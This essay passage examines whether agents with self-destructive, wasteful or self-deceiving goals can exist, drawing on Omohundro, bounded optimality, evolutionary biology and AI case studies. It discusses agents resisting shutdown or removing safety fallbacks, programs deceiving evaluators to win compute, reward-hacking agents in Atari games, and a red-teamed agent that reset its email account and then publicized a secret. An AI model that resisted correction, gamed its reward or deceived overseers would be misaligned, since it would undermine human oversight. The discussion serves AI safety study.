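Armstrong goes further and says that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include goals about intelligence and the goal of proving a particular mathematical statement that the agent could not prove if it were more intelligent. He excludes such goals, along with goals too complex to use, and claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other final goal can exist. He does not claim that an agent could keep the same combination of goal and intelligence over time. He allows even impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic within classical logic, because an agent can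 still try to achieve them.

This narrower claim covers the agents that want a different goal, to destroy themselves, or to use up their resources, unless those resources include the computing power they think with. The agent that wants to be wrong is a borderline case. Its goal concerns its beliefs, but Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals effectively, and an agent with enough false beliefs will lose that ability.

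The faster short-lived agents get what they want, the rarer they are at any moment. Suppose a factory switches on 1,000 robots a day, ten of which want to be off. These ten succeed after one day, and the other 990 run for 100 days. After 100 days of production, 10 robots that want to be off are running, along with 99,000 that don't. About one running robot in 10,000 then has the perverse goal, even though the factory gives it to one in 100.

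If the ten robots spend 50 days deleting their backup copies before they act, 500 of them are running at any time, or about one in 200. If their owners keep them away from their plugs for the full 100 days, they are as common among running robots as among new ones. Persistence therefore filters out agents that achieve such a goal quickly, but not those that are patient or that others prevent from acting.

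It also has less effect on some perverse goals than on others. An agent that wants a different goal may survive long, but it gives up the perverse goal as soon as it succeeds. An agent that wants to be wrong can keep its goal and last as long as any other, provided its false beliefs are harmless.

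## How designers and evolution shape bounded agents

Whether perverse agents are rare depends partly on where agents get their goals. In *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, a talk summary, Omohundro (2011) writes that the systems we care about are "not arbitrarily irrational", because designers or evolution build them to do particular things. The slides *Minds Making Minds* (Omohundro, 2011) list the same five examples as the 2012 chapter, but under the heading "Irrationality" and without the word "perverse". The next slide lists shapers, the designers or processes that determine how other systems behave, such as economies that shape corporations to make profits and parents who shape children to fit into society.

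### The formula for a rationally-shaped system

In Omohundro's model, the shaped system is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Two rules determine everything it does. The action rule A gives the action it takes in each state. The transition rule T gives its next state, which depends on its present state and what it senses. A fully rational shaper picks the pair of rules that maximises

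Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)), with (A, T) in C

Here S_t is what the system senses at step t, x_t is its state at that step, and N is the number of steps. The sum runs over every possible sequence of sensations. C is the class of systems the shaper can choose from, such as all machines with at most 16 states.

U and P are the shaper's utility function and prior, and the shaped system need not have either. A fully rational agent recalculates its best action at every step, but a shaper chooses the system's rules once, in advance, and the system then follows them.

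### From constant action to full rationality

Omohundro argues that the best kind of system depends on how much computation designers or evolution can give it. At the lowest level, the best system always does the same thing, like the agent on a line that always steps left.

A system on a grid has to do slightly more. Suppose the grid is five squares by five, with food in the centre and electric shocks on the 16 squares around the edge. Each step on the food is worth 1 and each shock −1. If the system starts on a random square, the best constant action is to stay there, which has an expected value of 1/25 − 16/25 = −0.6 per step. Always moving in one direction is worse, because the system ends up against an edge.

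Now suppose the system can sense whether it is to the left or right of the centre, and whether it is above or below. In the slides, Omohundro says the best rule is to correct the horizontal position first, then the vertical one, and to stay put at the centre. This takes the system to the food in at most four moves. He calls it a stimulus-response system because each action depends only on what the system senses at that moment.

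Learning is worthwhile when the shaper doesn't know something that the system could find out. In Omohundro's example, a machine chooses between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. Suppose the shaper considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for each lever, and the machine gets two pulls. If the machine has only one state, it pulls the same lever twice and gets one payoff on average.

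A machine with two states can start with the left lever and switch to the right one if the left doesn't pay. Half the time the first pull pays, and the chance that the same lever pays again is then 2/3. Otherwise the machine tries the other lever, which has a 1/2 chance. The second pull therefore pays with probability

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12

and the machine expects about 1.08 payoffs in total. The extra state is worth 1/12 of a payoff, so a shaper who has to pay more than that for it should build the simpler machine. With many pulls, the best machine tries both levers for a while and then settles on the one it believes is better.

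Deliberation can save memory. Suppose a system has 2,000 units of memory and could be in any of ten complicated worlds. A full table of the right actions for one world takes 1,000 units, while a compressed model of that world takes 50. The system can't store all ten tables, but it can store all ten models in 500 units, find out which world it is in, and work out the table for that world.

Omohundro places systems that reason about their own reasoning above deliberative ones, followed by systems that can redesign themselves completely and then by fully rational systems. A larger class C never lowers the best expected utility, because the shaper can still choose any of the simpler systems. But each addition usually helps less than the one before, so the shaper should stop when the benefit no longer justifies the extra computation. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects persist alongside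 mammals, since the benefits of a larger brain don't justify the resources it needs in a simple enough niche.

### Bounded optimality

A 1995 paper had already proposed a similar definition. According to Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other that its machine could run. The best program l maximises

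Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E), with l in L_M

where M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. E is a possible environment, p(E) is its probability, and V is the utility of what happens in E when M runs l.

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that accounts for the time an agent spends thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. They therefore judge a program by what its machine does at every moment, including while it is still calculating and takes no action.

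In one of their examples, a program can use any of three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the designer knows that the program has 8 seconds, the slowest procedure is best. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the designer should prefer it even though its answers are worse.

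Russell and Subramanian's definition ties the choice of program to a particular machine and its speed. Omohundro's is looser, because C can reflect any kind of limit. He also adds a shaper with its own goals and beliefs, which lets him apply the definition to evolution, economies and systems that redesign themselves. Others have applied the idea of limited rationality to psychology. Tom Griffiths, in a conversation published by Edge, describes a related approach to human thought called resource rationality.

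In both definitions, the utility function is part of the designer's problem. Russell and Subramanian describe it as "external to the agent and its environment" and note that an agent need not represent it. So neither definition specifies what a well-designed agent should want, and an agent with a very odd goal can be the best choice if its behaviour serves the designer.

The best system is hard to find under both definitions. The memory of an eight-megabyte computer can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the one that plays the best chess. Omohundro's shaper has the same difficulty. With ten states, ten sensations and ten actions, there are 10^100 possible transition rules and 10^10 action rules, or 10^110 pairs. Checking them all would take far longer than the 2 × 10^41 steps that a fully rational agent needed for one decision in the earlier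 example. Real shapers are therefore bounded too, and may build something much worse for their purposes than the system that is best according to the formula.

### What the formula permits

The 2011 slides list theorems stating that rational systems won't change their utility functions, will resist shutdown and will seek more resources. The theorems assume that the agent's mind lies outside its environment and that utility depends only on the environment. These assumptions rule out goals about the agent's own goals or beliefs, much as Assumption 8 does in the paper by Everitt and colleagues.

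The formula for shaped systems does not restrict the shaper's U in this way. If a shaper wants a machine that burns whatever resources it gets, the best machine by the formula is one that burns them efficiently. And if C contains only one system, that system is the best choice whatever the shaper wants. This gives some support to Allen and Wallach's complaint that "as rational as possible" allows everything. The formula is precise once we specify U, P and C, but someone who can choose all three after seeing how a system behaves can call almost any system rationally shaped.

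A shaper can also produce an agent with a fixed false belief without making any mistake. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the left lever pays on 60 per cent of pulls and the right one on 40 per cent, and gives a 5 per cent chance to the reverse. Over 100 pulls, a machine that always pulls left has an expected payoff of

0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59

Even a machine that pulled the better lever from the start would get only 60 payoffs. The ability to learn can therefore add at most 1 payoff, and a shaper should leave it out if including it means giving up more than that. In one case in twenty, a machine without it will pull the worse lever forever, as if it were certain that this lever was better, although its fully rational shaper was never certain of that.

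Self-destruction can be the best design too. Suppose a surveillance drone is worth 10 to its designer if it returns, which happens on 80 per cent of flights. On the other 20 per cent an enemy captures it, and the loss of its secrets costs the designer 100. If the drone destroys itself on capture, the cost is only 5. A flight is then worth

With self-destruction: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

Without it: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

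Leaving the drone on the ground is worth 0, so the designer should fly it only if it can destroy itself. The mechanism doesn't have to be very reliable. If it goes off by mistake on a fraction q of the flights that would have ended safely, a flight is worth 7 − 12q, which is positive when q is below about 58 per cent.

Whether this drone wants to destroy itself depends on how the designer builds it. A simple drone could have a fixed response to capture and no goals. A more sophisticated one could share the designer's utility function and destroy itself only to protect the secrets. The designer could also make destruction after capture a final goal, so that the captors have nothing to offer the drone in exchange for its cooperation. Only the last design resembles the agent on Omohundro's list, but all three get the same score from the formula if they behave the same way.

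Omohundro himself proposed machines that switch themselves off. In his 2011 slides, he suggested creating safety through "controlled irrationality", and the safety properties he wants designers to prove include reliable shutdown in specified conditions. In 2012 he recommended, as a general fallback, that a system turn itself off if anything isn't as expected. These systems need not have shutdown as a final goal, but they show that a designer's purposes can include a machine's shutdown.

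The exclusion of perverse agents therefore rests on a factual claim about what designers want and what evolution favours. Omohundro's best evidence concerns designers with a lot at stake. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) discusses Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system. Each interception takes two missiles that cost $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The system has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of intercepting. For example, if a rocket would do $1 million of damage in a town and an interception succeeds 90 per cent of the time, firing is worthwhile only if the rocket has more than about an 11 per cent chance of hitting the town.

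This is a good reason to expect designers to want consistent decisions when lives depend on them. It gives designers no reason to avoid building agents that destroy themselves or use resources when the task requires it. The interceptors in this example do not survive a successful mission.

### Competition as a corrective

Omohundro also expects competition to remove exploitable flaws such as circular preferences, whatever a system's makers intended. But he said in 2008 that economics and evolution can only put pressure on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting, and in 2012 he acknowledged that an irrationality can persist if no competitor yet exists to exploit it. He expected self-improving machines to repair even unexploited flaws, provided the repair did not take too many resources.

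The proviso could exempt many flaws. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will find a flaw and take 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20, so the machine should leave the flaw alone if repairing it costs 30. Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the drawbacks of becoming completely immune to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. To exploit an agent's preferences, a rival has to know them, want to take advantage of them and have the means. A rival can also use fraud or force, which work even against agents with perfectly consistent preferences.

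Bales points out that some successful institutions have cyclic preferences, a flaw that competition is supposed to remove. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies keep voting, presumably because such cycles do little harm in practice or because voting has other advantages.

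A machine with circular preferences may also see repairing them as a loss. Bales imagines a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to leave out one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it will pay to exchange C for A. But the original system prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for a worse outcome. This is a reason to doubt Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems will repair their own irrationalities.

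Markets can even protect irrational agents. In an early version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that agents in competitive markets without transaction costs are immune to sequences of trades that leave them strictly worse off. With transaction costs, such losses are plausible only for agents who are wrong about their own future behaviour. The later version, Laibson and Yariv (2007), explains that competition protects vulnerable consumers whom a monopolist could have exploited. For example, if the toll collector who charged the circling driver a dollar a leg had rivals offering the same road, they would undercut each other until nobody profited from the driver's confusion, although he would still waste petrol.

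Competition can't correct an agent that wants to get rid of its resources, but it can leave the agent with nothing, and so with little influence on what happens later. This selects for agents that hold on to resources, and it works against generous agents as well as perverse ones.

Competition can also favour systems that don't serve their owners' purposes. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models profit-seeking firms that use AI to automate production, including the production of AI itself. Machines that skew production towards making more machines can then displace efficient ones. If the systems are not perfectly transparent, the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. The successful machines in this model are the opposite of self-destructive, which fits Omohundro's prediction that the basic drives will be common.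 But the model also shows that even if we know what firms want, we may not be able to predict what kind of system will spread.

### Evolution compared with a rational shaper

In the formula, the shaper compares every system in C before choosing one, but natural selection acts only on variants that already exist and has no prior about the future. An organism's ancestral environments take the place of P. Allen and Wallach's squirrels act sensibly in woods and badly on roads, much like a machine whose designer gave roads a probability of zero. Omohundro similarly thinks that people come closest to behaving rationally in situations that were common in our evolutionary past.

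Evolution need not maximise reproductive success either. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with a standard result, Fisher's fundamental theorem. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. For example, if half of a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The fitter type makes up three quarters of the next generation, so the average rises to 2.5.

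Mutation can change this result. Suppose fitness depends on two continuous traits and has a peak at one combination of them. In Harris's model, the long-run growth rate of a population around the peak is

λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the fitness at the peak, d is the number of traits, and ν is the squared size of a typical mutation divided by the squared width of the peak. With d = 2, a narrow peak with a fitness of 10 and ν = 4 gives a growth rate of about 1.7. A broad peak with a fitness of only 5 and ν = 0.25 gives about 3.0. The population on the lower peak takes over because its mutated offspring are still fairly fit. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

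A fully rational shaper that could copy its designs exactly would have chosen the higher peak. Evolution also favours self-preservation less than the phrase "survive and replicate" suggests, since selection can favour an organism's death if it leads to enough copies of the organism's genes.

Machines that people design may lack even the tendencies that evolution does produce. *The Selfish Machine* attributes to Zador and LeCun the argument that AI systems will not develop human-like drives for dominance because natural selection did not produce those systems. The usual reply is that such drives can follow from almost any goal. But if the argument is right about dominance, it should also apply to the fear of death. A machine would then avoid its own destruction only if its goal gave it a reason to or its designer built it to.

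AI systems that design their successors fall somewhere between evolution and a deliberate shaper. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves that populations adapt faster when their members also search for improvements themselves than when they adapt through selection alone. Harris shows that faster change need not be improvement. In his model, each program designs its own descendants, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give it. Without further assumptions, fitness can fall towards zero, for example if each program has only one possible successor and each successor is worse.

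Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. A program that always replaces its goal with a different one doesn't meet this second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee this convergence for a population that could come to include such programs, although fitness might still rise.

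Even when the theorem applies, the systems that spread are those that score best on the measure people use to allocate computing power, and that measure may not match what people want. If people judge programs partly by impression, deceiving them can add to a program's fitness just as real ability does. A program that scores 6 for ability and 3 for deception, for a total of 9, will outcompete an honest one that scores 7 for ability. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, could reduce this risk.

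## Real systems that destroy themselves, waste or misjudge

Omohundro's exclusion is partly a claim about which systems exist. A system that harms itself is a counterexample only if it has goals and wants the harm for its own sake. Plenty of systems seem to qualify. Fuses melt, honeybees die after stinging, peacocks carry enormous tails, and software agents sometimes shut themselves down in the middle of a job. To test whether a system wants the harm for its own sake, we can ask what it would do if it could get the same result without the harm. The robot with the faulty motor would choose a repair over the crusher, unlike the robot that values its own destruction. If a system has no goals, we have to ask whose purpose its destruction serves.

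### Machines that end themselves by design

An electrical fuse is a thin wire that melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows through it. A 50 pence fuse that protects a £400 amplifier is worth fitting if the chance of a surge that would wreck the amplifier is more than 1 in 800. The preference for keeping the amplifier belongs to its owner, since the fuse has no beliefs and ranks no outcomes. If we count the fuse as part of the amplifier, the machine loses a cheap part and keeps the expensive ones, so it doesn't destroy itself.

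A guided missile is closer to being an agent, since it estimates where its target is and steers accordingly. A heat-seeking missile can even have something like a false belief, because a flare can fool it. But a missile's goal is to hit the target, not to destroy itself. One that could hit the target and fly home would achieve the same goal, and its owner wouldn't have to buy another. A missile also needs power, working electronics and protection from jamming to reach its target, so it has a reason to survive until then. The same is true of the interceptors in Omohundro's Iron Dome example.

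A harder case is a toy that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought of in the early 1950s and the mathematician Claude Shannon built. When someone turns on a switch on the outside of a box, the lid opens and a hand comes out, turns the switch off and goes back inside. The machine was designed only to switch itself off, but it doesn't want to be off. If someone tapes the switch in the on position, the hand makes the same movement. An agent that wanted to be off would look for another way, such as disconnecting the battery, and would have a reason to stop people from turning it on again.

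Omohundro's own fallback was for the system to turn off if anything is not as expected. He meant it for a hybrid system, which searches for actions that maximise a utility function but also has built-in actions, including the fallback, that designers can prove to be safe. He did not want to rely on the utility function alone, because a system whose utility function includes a constraint may not be capable enough to find the actions that obey it.

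By Omohundro's own theory, an ordinary agent would want to remove the fallback. A chess robot that expects to win 1,000 more games has the same reason to remove the fallback as to stop people from unplugging it. Omohundro warned that a system will look for ways around constraints that conflict with its desires, and he thought it much better to build systems that want to obey them.

But a robot that wants to obey this constraint must be willing to stop playing chess when something unexpected happens. Its designers could add a value for being off after a surprise, but the robot would still have a reason to disable the fallback if that value were below 1,000, and a reason to arrange a surprise if it were above 1,000. Thornley's theorem describes this difficulty for shutdown buttons. A robot that accepts being off in an emergency isn't on Omohundro's list of agents, because it doesn't want to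 be destroyed and someone can restart it. Still, his safety advice works best for a system whose goals partly reverse the drive to survive, so he can't dismiss every such goal as irrelevant to practical technology.

### Dying so that relatives can breed

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours an animal that dies for its relatives. His rule is that selection favours a costly act towards relatives if

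r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the animal loses by the act, b is the number of extra offspring its relatives raise as a result, and r is its relatedness to them, which measures how likely they are to share a gene by descent. An animal that would have raised two more offspring might die defending its siblings, who then raise five more than they otherwise would. If they are full siblings, r is 1/2 and rb is 2.5, which is more than 2, so selection favours the sacrifice. If they are half-siblings, r is 1/4 and rb is only 1.25, so selection does not favour it.

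The honeybee's sting is the best-known case. Its barbs lodge in a mammal's skin, so the sting tears out of the bee's body when she pulls away, and she dies. Under Hamilton's rule, a worker loses very little by dying, because workers rarely have offspring. If the queen has mated with 12 males that fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters is about 0.29. A worker that could otherwise expect 0.01 offspring then increases her inclusive fitness by dying if her death lets her sisters who become queens raise 0.035 more offspring in total.

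The bee doesn't need to want to die in order to sting. Her sting drives attackers away from the hive, and she can often sting another insect and survive. In Omohundro's terms, evolution has shaped her response to threats, much as a designer might build the surveillance drone to respond to capture.

Cells are a more extreme example. While a human hand is forming, the cells between the fingers break themselves down in an orderly way, and cells with badly damaged DNA often do the same later in life. Cells in one body are almost genetically identical, so their relatedness, r, is about 1, and most of them have no descendants that outlive the body. The goal "survive and replicate" fits cancer cells, many of which have lost the ability to die in this way, better than it fits healthy cells.

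Animals that die after breeding show that evolution can favour an early death without any benefit to siblings. Many Pacific salmon put so much of their bodies into one breeding season that they do not survive it. Suppose a fish could either lay 3,000 eggs and die, or lay 2,000 each year with a 10 per cent chance of surviving to breed the next. The second strategy produces an average of 2,000 / (1 − 0.1), or about 2,222 eggs over a lifetime, which is fewer than the first. It would produce more only if the chance of surviving each season were above one in three. The salmon dies because it puts so much into breeding, and a variant that laid 3,000 equally good eggs and lived would do better still.

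An agent can destroy itself and still have an ordinary goal. Omohundro allowed for such sacrifices, describing a chess robot whose utility function values good chess by any system anywhere. The robot would willingly give itself up if it became convinced that another robot was just as dedicated and could make better use of its resources. For example, it would do so if its parts would let the other robot win 1,500 extra games, while it could win only 1,000 itself.

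### Peacocks and waste

Evolution might also seem to produce organisms that waste resources. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) recounts how the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail attracts females because it makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one must be in good condition. Zahavi later argued that waste keeps signals honest, and that a special kind of selection favours waste over efficiency. If this were right, natural selection would regularly produce organisms built to waste resources, contrary to what Omohundro thought.

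Most biologists accepted the idea after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In a simple numerical version of his model, females prefer males with large tails, and this preference gives a large-tailed male 4 extra offspring. Growing a large tail reduces a strong male's offspring by 2 and a weak male's by 6. Strong males therefore gain 2 overall and weak males would lose 2, so only strong males grow large tails, and females can rely on a large tail as a sign of strength. Grafen concluded that this kind of loss keeps signals honest, and wrote that the signal "is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer."

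Penn and Számadó argue that the model doesn't support this conclusion. In the example, a strong male could lose nothing by growing the same tail and the signal would still be honest, as long as a weak male would lose 6 by growing it. Females can trust the signal because weak males would lose too much by cheating, and in an honest population no male suffers that loss. A mutation that reduced what strong males lose by growing the tail would spread. Penn and Számadó therefore think Grafen's model describes efficient investment, with each male investing what suits his condition. Zahavi had suggested something like this in 1977, and they regret that biologists confused it with his theory of waste.

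Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove the point for a broad class of models. A signaller, such as a hungry chick, asks for an amount z of some resource. The amount that is best for the receiver to give is ẑ. The signaller's benefit B(z) may go on rising after ẑ, in which case it would do better to ask for too much. Signalling keeps it honest by changing its fitness by an amount T(z), so that asking for ẑ is its best choice. Near ẑ, the general solution is

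T(z) = D − B′(ẑ) × (z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε) × (z − ẑ)²

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B, and ε is a positive number. Adding T to B gives

fitness ≈ B(ẑ) + D − ε × (z − ẑ)²

This is highest at z = ẑ whatever the value of D, the effect that signalling has on a signaller that asks for the honest amount. D can be negative, zero or positive, so an honest signal can harm the animal that gives it, but it can also do no harm or even benefit the animal.

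Such harm is hard to measure in real animals. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* found no harm to young birds from extra begging, although they begged more than the birds in 83 per cent of earlier studies. Harm might still appear at dishonest levels of begging, but these are hard to test because chicks that have eaten enough don't beg.

Even if Zahavi was right about peacocks, they would not resemble Omohundro's agent that wants to use up its resources. A male that could attract as many females without his tail would lose nothing by giving it up, but the agent would still have to use up its resources because that is its goal.

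In 2012, Omohundro proposed "energy encryption", a deliberate kind of waste for agents with ordinary goals. An agent stores its energy in a form usable only with a key, and deletes the key if someone attacks. Like the captured drone, it destroys something valuable only to keep it from an enemy. Suppose a rival would spend 10 units of energy to seize a store of 100. The rival gains 90 units without encryption but loses 10 with it, so it does better to trade for the energy. The owner loses nothing by deleting the key if it would have lost the store anyway.

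### False alarms and false beliefs

Animals can also be better off being wrong most of the time. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Staying does it 100 units of harm if a predator is there and none if not, while fleeing does it 1 unit of harm in either case. If the probability of a predator is p, the expected harm from staying is 100p, so the animal should flee whenever p is above 1 per cent. If p is 5 per cent, it should flee every time, although on average there will be no predator 19 times out of 20. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea into error management theory, which predicts that when one mistake does much more harm than another, selection will favour a bias towards the less harmful one.

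This doesn't require a false belief. An animal that correctly estimates a 5 per cent chance of a predator still has good reason to flee, just as a householder who thinks a fire unlikely has good reason to buy insurance.

An exaggerated belief would also make the animal flee, but it could cause mistakes in other decisions. Suppose the rustle is equally good evidence that a predator lives nearby. The animal can abandon its nest and lose 50, or stay and lose 100 if there is such a predator. It should leave only if the probability is above 50 per cent. With an accurate estimate of 5 per cent, it flees from the rustle but keeps the nest. If it inflates the estimate to 60 per cent, it abandons the nest too, losing 50 to avoid an expected loss of 5. We should therefore expect evolution to produce cautious actions more readily than false beliefs, at least in animals that use one belief for several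 decisions. In a very simple animal, a rustle may trigger flight directly and affect nothing else. There may then be no fact about whether the animal believes in the predator or is only being cautious.

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether evolution ever favours false beliefs. To qualify, a belief had to be more than a cautious way of acting, come from a system that was working normally, and be useful in itself, not just a by-product of a useful bias. Delusions failed because they come from a breakdown. Of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions, which are mildly flattering beliefs about one's own abilities and prospects, met all three conditions.

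A patient with a 30 per cent chance of full recovery might believe her chance is 60 per cent. Her confidence makes her keep up her exercises, which raises her actual chance to 40 per cent. She is still wrong, but she is better off than if she had known the truth and given up. Researchers disagree about how large such benefits are, and overconfidence can also do harm, for instance in a driver.

If McKay and Dennett are right, Omohundro cannot assume that evolution always favours accurate beliefs. But the patient doesn't want to be wrong, since she hopes her chance really is 60 per cent and would be pleased to hear it from a doctor. Unlike the agent that is sure of the wrong physics, she could still change her mind if she heard bad news.

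### Failures in training

Learning systems can harm themselves in ways that nobody intended, so they are a test of whether designers' purposes rule out perverse agents. In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports a known exploit in which the agent deliberately dies at the end of the first level. It can then replay part of that level, where it scores more than it would on the second. If, for example, the replay is worth 3,000 points and playing on is worth 1,000, dying gains the agent 2,000. The agent's goal is to score points, and it would stop dying if playing on scored more.

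Saunders and colleagues wanted agents that would never die on the first level, even while learning. A person watched the agent play for 4.5 hours and blocked dangerous moves, and then a program trained on those decisions took over. This reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. They also trained comparison agents with no blocking but with a penalty for dying that was 15,000 points greater than the best score. These agents could no longer gain by dying, yet they never stopped dying completely, and occasionally one got stuck in a policy that made it die quickly. In *Pong*, where the penalty was for entering part of the screen, such relapses happened because the agent avoided the area for so long that it forgot what it had learned about the penalty and had to go back to learn it again.

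An agent may keep dying because its reward favors dying, or because it has learned badly. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper about teaching machine learning, shows how to tell the two apart. A simulated agent moves around a small world that contains pits, and falling into one ends the run. When the reward for falling in is 5, the best policy is to avoid the pits, but the agent learns to seek them out because they are a convenient shortcut. When the reward is above about 7.77, falling in is the best policy. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to head for the nearest pit in all ten training runs. To distinguish the two cases, one has to calculate the best policy for the reward and compare it with what the agent does, since watching the agent isn't enough.

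The agent with the reward of 20 comes close to having self-destruction as a final goal, because it gets the reward for the fall itself. Saunders and colleagues also trained a "catastrophe loving" agent, which earned points in *Pong* for entering the forbidden area. They used it to check that their blocking program would stop an agent that was trying to get there, and the program did. People made both agents on purpose, one for a lesson and the other for a test, so designers can have good reasons to build agents with such goals, much as Goldstein and Robinson suggest for shutdown-seeking AI.

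Accidental failures more often involve an ordinary goal that the designer measured badly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Its reward was the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. A boat that hit the targets without catching fire would have scored just as well.

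Even an expert can mistake a good move for self-sabotage. The same collection describes Diplodocus, Meta AI's agent for a version of the war game *Diplomacy* in which players cannot talk. In one game it played England and abandoned its whole homeland, so it could not build new units. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this stunning. Diplodocus later took its homeland back and finished in a very strong position.

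Designers can also remove an agent's reason to do anything. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents to do tasks without breaking rules such as checking a condition before acting. If an agent is penalized for bad actions but not rewarded for finishing the task, its best policy is to do nothing, since it then breaks no rules. When they trained agents this way, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap". The agent is avoiding penalties, though it seems to be wasting its abilities, and the remedy is to reward it for completing the task.

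### Agents that shut themselves down by mistake

Software agents based on language models that work with real files and programs sometimes end their own sessions. In two trials described in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), a coding agent tried to stop a program it was running by killing every process whose launch command contained the program's name. The agent's own launch command included the full text of its task, which mentioned that name, so it killed itself as well. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports an agent that noticed duplicate Python processes and tried to start afresh by killing all Python processes, including its own.

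These agents defeated themselves without having a self-defeating goal. They were trying to continue their work, and a command that spared their own process would have served them better. They were wrong about the world, like the agent that is sure of the wrong physics, but nothing suggests they couldn't have been corrected. *ResearchGym* recommends letting agents stop only the processes they started themselves.

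In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to find weaknesses in a group of AI agents. One researcher gave a made-up password to an agent she didn't own and asked it to keep the password secret. She then pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, and she approved this twice. The reset wiped the agent's local email setup and cut it off from its mail, but the message was still in the provider's mailbox. The next day the agent published a long post about the incident, which told more people that there was a secret.

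The agent damaged its own equipment, failed to delete the email and then drew attention to it, which was self-defeating if its goal was secrecy. But we have no reason to think it wanted the damage, since deleting the email would have satisfied the request without it. It isn't clear that the agent had a stable goal at all. *Agents of Chaos* uses words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what an agent does and reports. The researchers were looking for failures, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

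### People who harm or deceive themselves

A theory of real agents also has to account for people who harm themselves. Many people who think about suicide want unbearable pain or despair to end, and many remain uncertain even in a crisis. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, which would be surprising if death were a settled final goal. Treatment, support or a change in circumstances can relieve the distress, and the wish to die may then pass. Death is usually a means of ending suffering, though this doesn't prove that nobody ever wants it for its own sake. A single fixed utility function also poorly describes someone whose wishes conflict and change from day to day.

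People who give their lives for others are easier to classify. A parent who goes back into a burning house to save a child wants the child to live, and would much rather they both got out.

A self-deceiver wants his belief to be true, even though self-deception looks more like the goal of being wrong. A man with a worrying symptom may put off seeing a doctor and persuade himself that he is well, but he wants to be well, or at least to feel safe. He would be relieved if a doctor confirmed that he was healthy, whereas an agent that wanted to be wrong would be disappointed to learn that its belief was true.

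The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others. Someone selling a faulty car is more convincing if he believes it is sound. His false belief helps him get what he wants, although it could seriously harm him if the car doesn't sell and he has to drive it home.
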